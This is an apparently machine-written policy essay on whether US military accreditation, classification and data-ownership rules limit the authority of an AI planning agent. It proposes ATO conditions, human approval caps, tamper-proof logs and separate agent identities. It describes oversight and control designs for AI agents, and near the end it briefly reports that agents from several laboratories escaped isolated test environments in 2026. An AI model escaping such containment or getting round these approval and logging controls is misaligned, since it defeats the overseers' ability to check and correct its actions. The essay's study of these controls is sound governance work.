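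The classification barrier is harder to lift. In an emergency that involves an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or a designee disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible. The information remains classified, and the provision does not authorise SIPRNet to hold TOP SECRET material, so the agent there would still need a SECRET version of the report on the threatened bridge.

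The commander has no authority over an ally's transport data or over nuclear weapons information. The ally might agree to share its data within the hour, but that would be its own decision. The Atomic Energy Act would still apply to the nuclear information, however much risk the commander accepted.

The restriction on write access could be the easiest to remove, because an administrator might need only a few minutes to change the setting. An agent that can already read the operations order could then move up two rungs of the ladder, from recommending changes to sending them, unless the ATO or a local rule required an officer's approval.

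The terms of the permission determine what happens after the crisis. Even during the war with Iran, the Pentagon attached conditions to exemptions from its ban on Anthropic's products. Davies's memo of 6 March 2026 limited them to critical missions with "no viable alternative" and required a plan for reducing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). The president's June memorandum also sets a one-year limit on exceptions for suppliers that agencies would otherwise have to drop, and requires agencies to report each exception in writing.

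A commander could give the planning agent temporary write access in the same way, with a stated purpose and an end date. If the administrator only changes the setting, the agent will keep that access until someone revokes it.

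## What do the barriers cost, and do they drive staff to riskier methods?

Barriers that limit an agent can also do harm. While staff wait for an approval, they do by hand work the agent could have done, and some may turn to unapproved tools.

### Slower staff work

Some of the strongest complaints about slow adoption come from people who used to run the programs. Radha Iyengar Plumb led the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz was the deputy assistant secretary for emerging capabilities. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), they write that the department's AI pilots succeed but rarely spread.

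They expect AI to cut the time it takes to draft a contract from weeks to hours and to reveal maintenance and supply problems earlier. In their worst case, the Pentagon has lost too many people to work in the old way and lacks the AI tools to work differently. They also cite a program for operations centres in which developers worked directly with officers, which produced a first usable version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later.

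All this suggests that delay is harmful, but Plumb and Horowitz say little about accreditation, classification or data owners. They mainly criticize the August 2025 decision to move the AI office into the Pentagon's research branch, which Plumb has an obvious reason to dislike. They also wrote before GenAI.mil launched, so their description of a department stuck in experiments is out of date for unclassified office work.

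The staff time lost to a delay is easy to estimate once someone has measured how much time an agent saves. If the planning agent would save the J-5 staff 20 hours a week, after subtracting the time they spend checking its work, a delay of 203 days, or 29 weeks, loses them 580 hours. But testers could catch errors during those 29 weeks, and a single wrong fuel figure that strands a convoy could easily do more harm than the loss of 580 staff hours.

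### Ukraine's Delta system

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official at CSIS, blamed the ATO in 2023, saying that Ukraine could move much faster partly because it had no such rules, according to DefenseScoop's *‘It’s about the DOD’*. Some Ukrainian AI tools had gone from an idea to use in combat within weeks.

Allen's CSIS paper, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, explains how the need for an ATO slows developers. A commercial developer can download TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI models, and start work immediately. On a Pentagon network, getting permission to install it may take months, and the approval would probably not cover later updates. A team that needs military data therefore cannot start building its model until its tools have an ATO.

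Allen accepted that the process existed for good reasons, but found officials who doubted that it made systems secure. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, complained that programs fill in a giant spreadsheet to get a three-year authorization to operate (ATO), then leave the system without updates until it is no longer secure.

Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted its own approval rules in June 2025. Resolution 712 requires a security authorisation, much like an ATO, for state systems that handle official or restricted information. The owner lists the protections the system needs, puts them in place, has an assessor check them and sends a declaration to the state communications security service. The service lists the system within 10 working days if the declaration is complete, or decides within 30 calendar days if the system holds state secrets. The owner must renew the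 authorisation every year and within six months of changing the protections, for example after modernising the system.

Those 10 days cover only the last step, so they are not comparable with the 6 to 18 months that an American ATO usually takes. Two features probably do save time. First, for systems without state secrets, the owner's officials are legally responsible for the declaration, and the service does not repeat the full assessment. Second, Ukraine's defence ministry has set one minimum standard for its own systems and those of the armed forces, according to its *MoD adopts new cybersecurity standards for information systems*. American authorizing officials still differ in what they require.

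Delta, which combines a live map, secure chat, drone video and planning tools, has been through several checks:

- The government formally approved its use in February 2023 and let the military host it in a cloud abroad, out of reach of some Russian attacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023).
- A consulting firm audited it in 2024. In Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *In Ukraine, for the first time, the cyber security of the combat*, the defence minister said that testers had previously used standards that were 20 years old.
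- It is one of only two Ukrainian state systems certified under the American RMF, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *DOT, the procurement agency of the MoD, is reinforcing cybersecurity*.
- A later outside assessment took two months, covered more than 160 requirements and found no deviations. It included Delta's AI platform for detecting vehicles, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*.

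Allen's explanation no longer fits Ukraine, and the minister's remark about old standards suggests that it was already too simple in 2023. Ukraine was also fighting for survival, and Allen himself stressed how closely its developers worked with soldiers. Either factor could speed up software delivery, whatever the approval rules.

Delta's AI tools appear to have little authority. One assistant explains how to use the system, drawing only on designated sources (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*). Other tools recognise enemy equipment in images and video, which gives service members more time to make decisions. The then defence minister put recognition accuracy at up to 70% and average detection time at 2.2 seconds (RBC-Ukraine, 2025). Units use a separate module to assign strike tasks on the map (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s AI war room just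 got real*, 2025).

These tools are on or near the lowest rung of the planning agent's ladder. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away. Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, although Small Wars Journal has discussed a disputed August 2026 report of killings by fully autonomous drones. If Delta is typical, an army can field AI quickly without giving it much authority, because commanders can limit its tasks directly.

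### Do rivals face barriers too?

Plumb and Horowitz warn that Chinese adoption is accelerating. A common reply is that China's armed forces have data silos too. If so, the American delay matters less in a contest between the two countries. For example, if an American headquarters waited 203 days for a model and a Chinese headquarters waited 150, the Americans would be 53 days behind.

The 150-day figure is invented for the example. Plumb and Horowitz give no figures for how long Chinese units wait for software or how freely they share data, so their article is weak support for the claim that China is ahead. The reply that Chinese units also have silos needs the same evidence, because those silos might delay them by a week or a year.

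A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April that he was concerned by Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks, which could greatly reduce the time needed to plan each strike. Whatever barriers Russian staffs face have apparently not kept AI out of operational planning.

Even Ukraine has more than one battlefield system to connect. Janes described Kropyva as another popular one, alongside Delta, and said it was unclear when Delta would be fully integrated into the armed forces.

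### Unapproved apps and private AI accounts

The best-known case of a senior official going around approved systems involves Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On the evening of 14 March 2025, the head of Central Command emailed him details marked SECRET and NOFORN about planned strikes in Yemen. The next day, about two hours before the strikes began, Hegseth used his personal phone to send operational details to a group of 19 people, including a journalist, on Signal, a commercial messaging app.

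The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that some of Hegseth's message matched the classified email. Hegseth replied that he had the authority to declassify information and had written an unclassified summary. The inspector general accepted that he had this authority but found that he broke rules against using a personal phone and an unapproved app for nonpublic information.

Hegseth had access to approved equipment in this case. An aide whose job is to provide secure communications is always on duty with the secretary, and Hegseth followed the strikes from a secure room in his home. Eight officials also told investigators that he had created several Signal groups in which people allegedly discussed official business, according to News From The States. Convenience is a more likely motive than a lack of equipment, though Hegseth declined to be interviewed.

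Other cases better support the claim that the barriers drive staff to riskier methods. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviews seven earlier reports on unapproved messaging. Air Force staff at a logistics site in Romania that moved supplies to Ukraine sent official information over public networks because their command had not given them suitable equipment or clear guidance on classification. During the pandemic, some staff used personal laptops and unauthorised video apps because their organisations were unprepared for working from home.

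A few people may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, a motive that faster approvals would not remove. Four of 11 subordinates of a former Pentagon technology director said there was a perception that his team used an unapproved app to escape public information requests and record-keeping rules.

Nobody knows how common these workarounds are. The inspector general asked for a Pentagon-wide assessment, but the responsible office said it could not measure use that broadly, citing legal authority and privacy. It offered to include two questions in a survey planned for 2027, which the inspector general considered too late and insufficient. By September 2025, 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports were still open.

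Evidence about AI is thinner still:

| Practice | Evidence | How common? | Did a barrier cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved messaging apps | Confirmed cases in inspector general reports | Unknown | Sometimes, as in Romania |
| Risky use of experimental chatbots | The Army survey that Chiulli cited when he blocked NIPRGPT | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private AI accounts | An anecdote from the official who works faster at home | Unknown | The official blames missing features |
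| Copying by hand between systems | DISA's use of CDs and GAO's "swivel chair" work, both official practice | Unknown | Yes, missing connections |

Suppose the J-5 has no agent on SIPRNet, and a tired officer paraphrases part of the SECRET order for a chatbot on a private account. The barrier has then led to the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. The chatbot also has no ATO, the headquarters does not log its use, and none of the commander's limits apply to it.

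Whether refusing an approved agent reduces the total risk depends on how many people go around the refusal. Let *k* be the risk of a task on a private account divided by its risk on the approved agent, and let *p* be the share of tasks that staff move to private accounts when they have no approved agent. If they would have used the approved agent for all of those tasks, refusing it increases the total risk when

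*p* > 1/*k*.

If a private account is 20 times as risky as the refused tool, refusal protects more data than it exposes only while staff move fewer than one in 20 refused tasks to private accounts. Unless that share, *p*, is measured, neither reformers nor security officials can show which side of the threshold a headquarters is on.

Units can also work around the ATO lawfully. Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East, bought data from contractors who owned many of the drones and sensors and ran the AI on commercial computers. Data flowed into the military network but not back out, so the contractors' software did not need an ATO. Allen admired the results but expected the approach's usefulness to be limited, because such systems are hard to connect to classified networks. The planning agent could use a contractor's map of shipping, but it could not give the contractor's AI the SECRET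 order.

### Over-classification

Officials who mark too much information SECRET keep it from people and agents that could safely use it. The Pentagon memo that launched the ACME pilot says incorrect classifications trap data and make it harder for systems to work together, according to DefenseScoop. The pilot's supporters have not published a rate of incorrect classifications, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

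Missing markings can have the same effect as excessive ones. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that Central Command's email to Hegseth was correctly classified but that its paragraphs lacked the individual markings Pentagon rules require. If the planning agent read a ten-paragraph order with the same omission, and only two paragraphs contained information that allies may not see, it could not tell which two and would have to withhold all ten from an Australian officer. With proper markings, it could show the officer the other eight.

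In an allied headquarters, the barriers affect the plan itself. For example, an Australian transport officer who cannot see the route cannot point out that a bridge is too weak for the brigade's vehicles. American staff can ask for a releasable version, but that takes time, and they become more tempted to describe the route over a commercial app as the deadline approaches. The Pentagon's chief information office has conceded that its approved tools do not fully meet commands' needs for unclassified messaging with coalition partners.

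Officials can also classify too little. The staff in Romania mishandled classified information partly because nobody had told them what was classified. A general instruction to lower classifications could cause more such mistakes. Marking each paragraph with its own classification is safer because staff can share the harmless parts of a document without exposing the rest. CSIS suggests a similar approach for AI developers, who could receive the unclassified parts of a sensor's data while the classified parts stay on the military network.

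### Secrecy and oversight

Classification also keeps an agent's work from many people who might find fault with it. The planning agent's prompts, answers and logs would be SECRET if they drew on the operations order. A university researcher could not test whether the agent invents fuel figures, and a journalist could not compare its plans with what happened. Members of Congress could ask for a classified briefing, but they might see only the examples the headquarters chose.

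Withholding a record from both an agent and its overseers can cause an error and hide it. In the earlier fuel example, the agent reported a surplus because it could not read the air wing's reservation. If the Air Force also withholds that record from an Army auditor, the auditor sees the same 350,000 litres in the depot and concludes that the agent was right.

Giving the agent access to restricted data may not give the auditor access. An official who gives the agent access to the reservation grants it to one account for one purpose, and the auditor has to apply separately. As an agent gains access to more sets of restricted data, fewer people may therefore be cleared to check all of its work.

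The Signal inquiry shows how much overseers can depend on records that others keep and release. Senators asked for the inquiry in March 2025 and received the results in December. Chat settings had deleted some messages, so investigators relied partly on the transcript published by the journalist's magazine, The Atlantic. The inspector general has no authority over the White House or the intelligence agencies, and could not answer the senators' question about how their messaging policies compared. An officer who uses a private AI account could leave investigators in the same position unless the officer copies the records to an official system. The rules on messaging require this within 20 days.

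Defenders of secrecy can argue that a public list of an agent's faults would help adversaries exploit them, and that cleared inspectors and congressional committees can check the agents instead. This is a good reason to keep plans and vulnerabilities secret, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many agents have write access or how often officers reject their recommendations. Public criticism of a specific system still tends to depend on leaks, as with the NGC2 memo.

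### What joined data puts at risk

Reformers want to join silos so that agents can find what they need, but this also increases the harm a single agent could do. An agent given the same access to ten databases instead of one could leak or damage all ten.

The number of possible combinations of sources grows faster than the number of sources. Among *n* sources there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, any of which might reveal something that neither source reveals alone. If the War Data Platform grows from 700 sources to 1,500, the number of pairs rises from about 245,000 to 1.1 million. Most pairs will be harmless, and an agent can reach all of them only if it has access to the whole platform.

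Connections can also give intruders more ways in. Suppose that a headquarters uses ten systems, and that an intruder has a 4% chance of breaking into each one in a given year, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one break-in | Systems exposed by a break-in | Average number exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 34% | Usually 1 | 0.4 |
| Joined, with one entrance | 4% | 10 | 0.4 |
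| Joined, with all ten entrances still open | 34% | 10 | 3.4 |

Joining the systems leaves the average loss unchanged if there is only one entrance, but the loss then comes all at once in a rare disaster. If all the old entrances remain, the average loss is more than eight times as high. The table assumes that an intruder who gets in reaches everything, which good internal controls would prevent.

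Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer, makes a similar case in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus. He argues that GenAI.mil gives a hostile intelligence service more credentials, stored projects and software connections to probe. He also cites research showing that people often disclose more to a chatbot than to another person or a questionnaire, so users of an approved system may still tell it too much. He acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach.

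An agent can do similar damage by mistake. If it has write access to supply, transport and maintenance records, one wrong fuel figure could lead it to change a stock level, book the wrong number of trucks and postpone repairs. When staff retyped the figure at each boundary, they had three chances to notice the error.

Keeping networks separate also has security drawbacks. According to US Cyber Command figures that CSIS cited in 2023, the Pentagon had 15,000 networked environments and 23 cybersecurity providers, or about 650 environments per provider. A smaller number of shared platforms could be easier to monitor and update.

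A shared platform can also limit each agent to the data it needs. The planning agent's fuel check might need only depot stocks, existing reservations, consumption rates and the brigade's vehicle list. If its account can open only those four of the 1,500 sources, an intruder who takes over the account gets access to no others. But someone has to choose the sources and revise the choice whenever the task changes, and a busy administrator may find it easier to grant access to the whole platform.

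## Can a barrier built for secrecy limit autonomy?

Accreditation, classification and data ownership may limit an AI agent's authority, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Whether they limit it depends on what happens when somebody tries to give the agent more authority, and on who can refuse.

### The case for the barriers

The best argument that the barriers limit an agent's authority runs as follows:

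1. An agent can act only on data and systems that it can reach.
2. Each time someone wants to extend that reach, the barriers impose a wait, during which people can discover faults and write rules.
3. At several points a named official must accept a risk or grant access, and will have to answer for the result.
4. Where two systems have no connection, a person has to carry the agent's output across and can refuse to do so.
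5. People who have time, responsibility and a chance to refuse will sometimes set limits that they would not otherwise have set, and some of those limits will last.
6. Agents therefore end up with less authority than they would have had without the barriers.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people will use these opportunities to set limits. The Army's NGC2 platform provides some evidence for this. It gained lasting access controls after a named official objected in writing, but those controls do not limit what an AI application may decide.

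Signing an ATO also makes officials careful only about the failures they expect to be blamed for. People will ask who signed it if an intruder steals the operations order through the planning agent, but they are more likely to question the commander if the agent sends the brigade down the wrong road.

The human steps between systems may be weak checks too. Kane and Chaudhry recall that Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had become used to trusting them. A later inquiry found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data.

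Kane and Chaudhry also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Neither system is a planning agent, but both cases suggest that human review achieves little unless the reviewer has the time and information to disagree.

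### The case against them

The opposing argument is that the barriers measure the wrong thing:

1. To limit autonomy, a barrier must become harder to pass as an agent's authority grows.
2. Classification depends on how sensitive the data is, and accreditation on how secure the system is. An agent that drafts orders and one that sends them can be alike in both respects.
3. Officials who want the agent, or their superiors, can waive or shorten many of the requirements.
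4. Approval removes the barrier, and the agent may later gain more authority on the same network without another approval.
5. The barriers therefore change when an agent gains authority, but not how much it ends up with.

A barrier built for secrecy can limit autonomy even if nobody intended it to. If a supply database accepts no changes from other software, a planning agent cannot order fuel through it. But engineers can also remove this limit unintentionally, by connecting the database to other software so that staff have less to retype.

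Approval does not remove every barrier. Carroll points out that program managers often mistake an existing ATO for permission to use the same software anywhere, but the J-3 would need a new ATO before using the J-5's planning agent to direct current operations.

Carroll's own proposals could weaken this protection. She wants automatic reciprocity for defined classes of systems that meet a published set of critical controls, so a system with one valid ATO could spread through the services immediately. She would exclude nuclear command systems, nuclear submarines and next-generation fighter aircraft, a list that would not obviously include a planning agent.

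Carroll proposes replacing repeated paperwork with continuous testing by automated "red teams", which imitate attackers. These would probably find security holes sooner than an assessor with a checklist, but they would not necessarily notice that the agent had moved from advising to directing. Carroll has a serious reason for wanting speed, and quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software faults were waiting for an ATO.

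An approval can also give false comfort. Cody argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that institutional structures can reassure people without reducing the underlying risk. He offers no measurements, but an ATO could plausibly have this effect. An officer who hears that the planning agent "passed accreditation" may assume somebody checked its fuel calculations.

### Friction with a purpose

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, examines digital systems whose designers slowed them down to protect a value such as fairness or trust.

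The stock exchange IEX delays every electronic trade by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. An ordinary investor would never notice, but the delay hurts high-frequency traders, who profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. The iPhone also uses delays, making its user wait after a wrong passcode and wait longer after each further mistake.

Both systems mainly delay the behaviour their designers want to discourage, but in an ATO backlog, an agent that summarises reports may wait as long as one that sends orders.

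Ohm and Frankle also found that designers can usually adjust such delays. They imagine a regulator that slows down a face-recognition service by requiring it to run on a "server on Mars". The regulator could shorten the delay by moving the imaginary server to the Moon, 1.3 seconds away, or lengthen it to eight hours by moving the server to Neptune. Nobody can adjust the wait for an ATO this way, because it comes from backlogs, missing documents and staff shortages. People also don't always agree on which delays are desirable. High-frequency traders, for example, say that IEX is the one acting unfairly.

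Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, apply similar ideas to social media and online contracts. They treat friction as a means rather than a good in itself, and they want regulators to place it selectively, as towns do with speed bumps.

The example of online contracts resembles the problem of the tired officer. Users click "I agree" without reading because reading every contract would waste time, and the click soon becomes automatic. A website could instead show the most important terms and ask a question to check that the user understands them.

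A headquarters could do the same with the planning agent. Before releasing a changed order, an officer could be required to enter how much unreserved fuel the depot holds, with the agent's own figure hidden. Looking up the reservations would give the officer a chance to catch the false surplus in the earlier fuel example. If officers had to do this fifty times a day, they would find a quick way to answer, so the question should appear only before decisions that are hard to reverse.

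Frischmann and Benesch also defend "seams", the boundaries where people can stop and decide. Infinite scrolling on social media removes a seam, because the user never reaches the end of a page and so never has to choose whether to go on. Retyping a fuel request from one system into another is also a seam. Engineers who connect the two systems can remove the retyping but keep the decision by requiring a supply officer to confirm each request.

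Neither article studied military staffs, so both are more useful as sources of designs to try than as evidence that officers would check plans more carefully. Frischmann and Benesch write that critics should measure the costs of friction instead of assuming them. The benefits of friction should also be measured rather than assumed.

### Four tests

The arguments on both sides suggest four questions to ask of each barrier.

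| Test | Accreditation | Classification | Data silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it respond when delegated authority rises? | Partly. A new mission needs a new ATO, but a new write permission may not count as a significant change. | No. Summarising a SECRET order and rewriting it both happen at SECRET. | Partly. Owners can grant read and write access separately, but they control only their own records. |
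| Does it hold under urgency? | Weakly. An official can issue a conditional approval quickly. | Mostly. Installing a model on another network takes engineering work, and the emergency exception covers disclosure to people, not rules for networks. | Weakly inside the Pentagon, where senior officials can order the release of data. More firmly for an ally's data. |
| Is the person who can waive it independent of the person who wants the agent? | Partly. The authorizing official is usually outside the program, but Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive Pentagon rules. | Mostly. A commander cannot change the rules, although the president, who can, has also ordered faster adoption of AI. | Partly. The owner is often outside the task force, but Michael can overrule an owner inside the Pentagon. |
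| Is the time gained used for testing? | For security, yes. Officials rarely have to test how the agent plans. | Rarely. The time goes into installation and approval of transfers. | Rarely. The time goes into negotiating access and building connections. |

Of these barriers, classification holds up best under pressure but responds least to changes in an agent's authority. It can keep the planning agent off JWICS during a war without stopping the agent from rewriting orders on SIPRNet. This is a serious failing, because even a slow, independent review cannot limit an agent's authority if increasing that authority does not require a review.

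Data owners come closest to directly controlling what an agent is authorized to do, because they can refuse it write access. But a supply agency does not decide whether the agent may order a brigade to move, and a dozen owners may each make a sensible decision about their own tables without ever discussing what the agent does with all of them.

Testers would need agreed methods before they could make better use of the waiting time. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, and the Pentagon was relying on benchmarks from its suppliers. Suppliers have an interest in choosing tests that their products pass.

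### Rules that address autonomy directly

The Pentagon already has a rule about how much machines may decide, but it concerns weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

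The directive deals with authority much more explicitly than an ATO does. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

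Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one requires this review. So does any substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets that goes beyond what the officials approved. A similar rule for the planning agent would require a new decision when it moved from drafting orders to sending them.

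The directive is weaker on independence. One of the three officials who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael holds that post and also leads the effort to remove barriers to AI, though he is not among the three who approve fielding. According to SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots*, the deputy secretary can also bypass either the development or the fielding review for an urgent military need.

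#### Planning agents fall outside

The 2023 directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not apply to an agent that plans a brigade's move and counts its fuel. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it appears not to cover agents like Army Cyber Command's.

It is less clear whether the directive covers targeting agents. If the Agent Network suggests a target and a commander attacks it with a guided missile, the directive covers the missile but perhaps not the software that suggested the target. Even if officials treated the software and missile as one weapon system, the commander's choice of target could make it semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons need rigorous testing but are exempt from the senior review.

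CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, should itself be treated as a weapon system. That would bring much more targeting software under the directive. An agent that orders the movement of fuel and trucks would probably remain outside it, although a wrong movement order can also get soldiers killed.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). US Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

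The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions, citing the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare." For planning agents, the wording of the exclusion matters most. A revision could narrow the exclusion, or it could loosen the rules for weapons and leave the status of staff software unchanged.

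#### Doctrine and contracts

Military doctrine can give an agent more authority without changing any of the three barriers. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that people initiate actions in current practice. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that use AI, but does not supply them.

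A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The scope of that assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. Delegation by a commander who followed the new doctrine would not be autonomy creep, because a written policy would allow it. But the Pentagon approved that policy without announcing it, and an agent on SIPRNet could take on the larger role without changing networks or classification level.

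Doctrine can also protect human decisions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the joint targeting manual calls for positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Unlike an authorization to operate (ATO), these steps concern the decision itself, but they work only if analysts have enough time for them.

Suppliers could also limit autonomy through their contracts, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the June memorandum, issued after the dispute over Claude, ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the Pentagon uses their technology. Any lasting limit on the planning agent would therefore have to come from the government.

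### An ATO that limits authority on purpose

An authorizing official can already attach conditions to an ATO. An ordinary memo for the planning agent might let it run on SIPRNet for three years with a list of security controls. A memo that also limited its authority could look like this:

| Subject | Condition | How the headquarters enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Only the version that testers examined may run. | The server rejects any other version. |
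| Permitted tools | The agent may search the current order, intelligence summaries and supply tables, and run a fuel calculator. It has no mail tool. | A gateway blocks calls to every other tool. |
| Write permissions | The agent may create and edit drafts in its own folder. It may not change the official order or supply records. | An administrator outside the J-5 controls the account's permissions. |
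| Human approval | An officer must approve each change before it enters the order, and the J-3 must release the order. A supply officer must confirm each fuel request. | The systems accept these actions only from personal accounts that the agent cannot use. |
| Logs | The system records every source the agent reads, every tool it uses, every change it proposes, and each officer's decision and the time it took. | The logs go to a store that neither the agent nor the J-5 can alter. |
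| New review | A new model, tool, data source, mission or write permission needs a new decision. So does the removal of an approval step. | The agent falls back to read-only access if its settings no longer match the memo. |

The write permissions would achieve some of what Biba's integrity rules require, because the agent can propose any action but cannot turn a proposal into an order.

The last row closes a gap that would otherwise allow autonomy creep. An administrator could no longer give the agent write access by quietly changing a setting, because the change would switch off all its write access until an official signed a new memo.

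#### Who sets the limits?

An authorizing official is a cybersecurity specialist and arguably shouldn't tell a commander which staff decisions to delegate, so the two should divide the work. The commander would decide in writing what the agent may do, and the official would turn that decision into permissions, check that they work and refuse unapproved changes. The commander could still delegate more, but would have to say so openly.

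This would not make the limits strict. A commander might let the agent send every order, and the official would have no grounds to object if the system were secure. An upper limit on what commanders may delegate requires a department-wide rule like Directive 3000.09.

#### Approvals that people can keep up with

An approval step also fails if the agent produces work faster than an officer can check it. If a proper check takes four minutes, one officer can check 120 changes in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. If the agent proposes 600, the officer has 48 seconds for each. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each change could approve 1,440 in a shift, but without checking them properly.

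The memo could therefore cap the agent at 100 proposed changes per officer per shift, the kind of adjustable delay that Ohm and Frankle describe. The official could lower the cap if the logs showed officers approving changes in a few seconds, or raise it if checks proved quick and accurate.

The time officers take to review a draft is only a rough sign of attention. Testers could measure attention better in exercises by planting, say, 50 errors in the agent's drafts and counting how many the officers find. If officers caught 45 in spring and 30 in autumn, the approval step would be catching a third fewer errors, with no change to the software, the permissions or the ATO.

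#### Updates and reciprocity

A detailed memo would be slow to maintain if every new model needed the full procedure. If a new model has the same permissions as the previous one, the official could treat it as a routine change and approve it after a standard set of planning tests, keeping the full procedure for new tools and write access. The headquarters could then keep its models nearly up to date without giving them more authority each time.

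The Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted software development offers a template for the record-keeping. It requires programs to keep a record of models and requires AI services used for proprietary software to let designated authorities audit and monitor that use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These duties do not apply to an agent that drafts orders, but an authorizing official could copy them into the memo.

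If another headquarters accepted the ATO through reciprocity, it should also accept the conditions attached to it. Carroll's automatic reciprocity would then extend the limits to each headquarters that adopted the agent. Otherwise, a second headquarters could start using the same software with none of the restrictions.

### Making the limits hold

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories got out of test environments meant to isolate them, so a boundary defined in documents also needs technical enforcement.

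#### A separate identity for the agent

Enforcement starts with knowing whether a request comes from an officer or an agent. If the planning agent works through an officer's account, it has all of that officer's permissions. It could then both propose and approve a change, and the log would show the officer's name both times.

Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that Douglas Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified identity system for AI agents across agencies. His office planned to begin testing identity tools in operational settings that autumn. An agent would get something like a digital birth certificate, which systems could check before granting it permissions.

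Under zero trust security, a network checks each user and device instead of trusting everything already inside it, and it normally gives a user as little access as possible. Cossa says agents have disrupted this practice, because people now want to give an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". He wants a common identity system with fine-grained permissions, so that data goes only to the functions that need it.

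That would make the ATO conditions much easier to enforce. A supply database could recognise the planning agent and let it read depot stocks but not change them, even when an officer with write access had started the task. But an identity system only applies the permissions people give it, so if someone decides the agent's function includes sending orders, the system will let the agent send them.

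At the same conference, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he expects adversaries to increasingly exploit human weakness, including exhaustion. He thinks need-to-know restrictions on the data itself can contain the damage from one person's mistake. The same restrictions would contain the damage if a tired officer approved a bad change by the planning agent.

#### NIST's overlays

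Authorizing officials would also need a common starting point, or each would write a different memo. NIST proposed one in August 2025, when it began work on "overlays" for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The proposal included separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

An overlay for agents could help an assessor who has never examined an agent by turning general rules such as least privilege into specific questions about tools, accounts and logs. It would still be a security document. An official could use it to work out how to enforce an approval step, but the commander or Pentagon policy would have to require that a person approve movement orders.

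### Britain's alternative to accreditation

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to replace accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design. The people responsible for a project now have to build in security from the start and manage the risk for as long as the system is in use, instead of seeking a certificate from a separate accreditor.

This has one clear advantage for an AI agent, because risk management continues after sign-off and so covers a change of model or permissions six months later. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the approach has worked, because it relies largely on risk decisions inside projects that the ministry has good reason to keep confidential.

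The drawback is that if the team that wants the planning agent also owns the risk, nobody outside the team has to agree before the agent gains write access. A headquarters could combine the two systems by letting the project team manage routine updates and requiring an outside official to sign off on any change that lets the agent do more without an officer. The official would then have far fewer decisions to make and more time for each.
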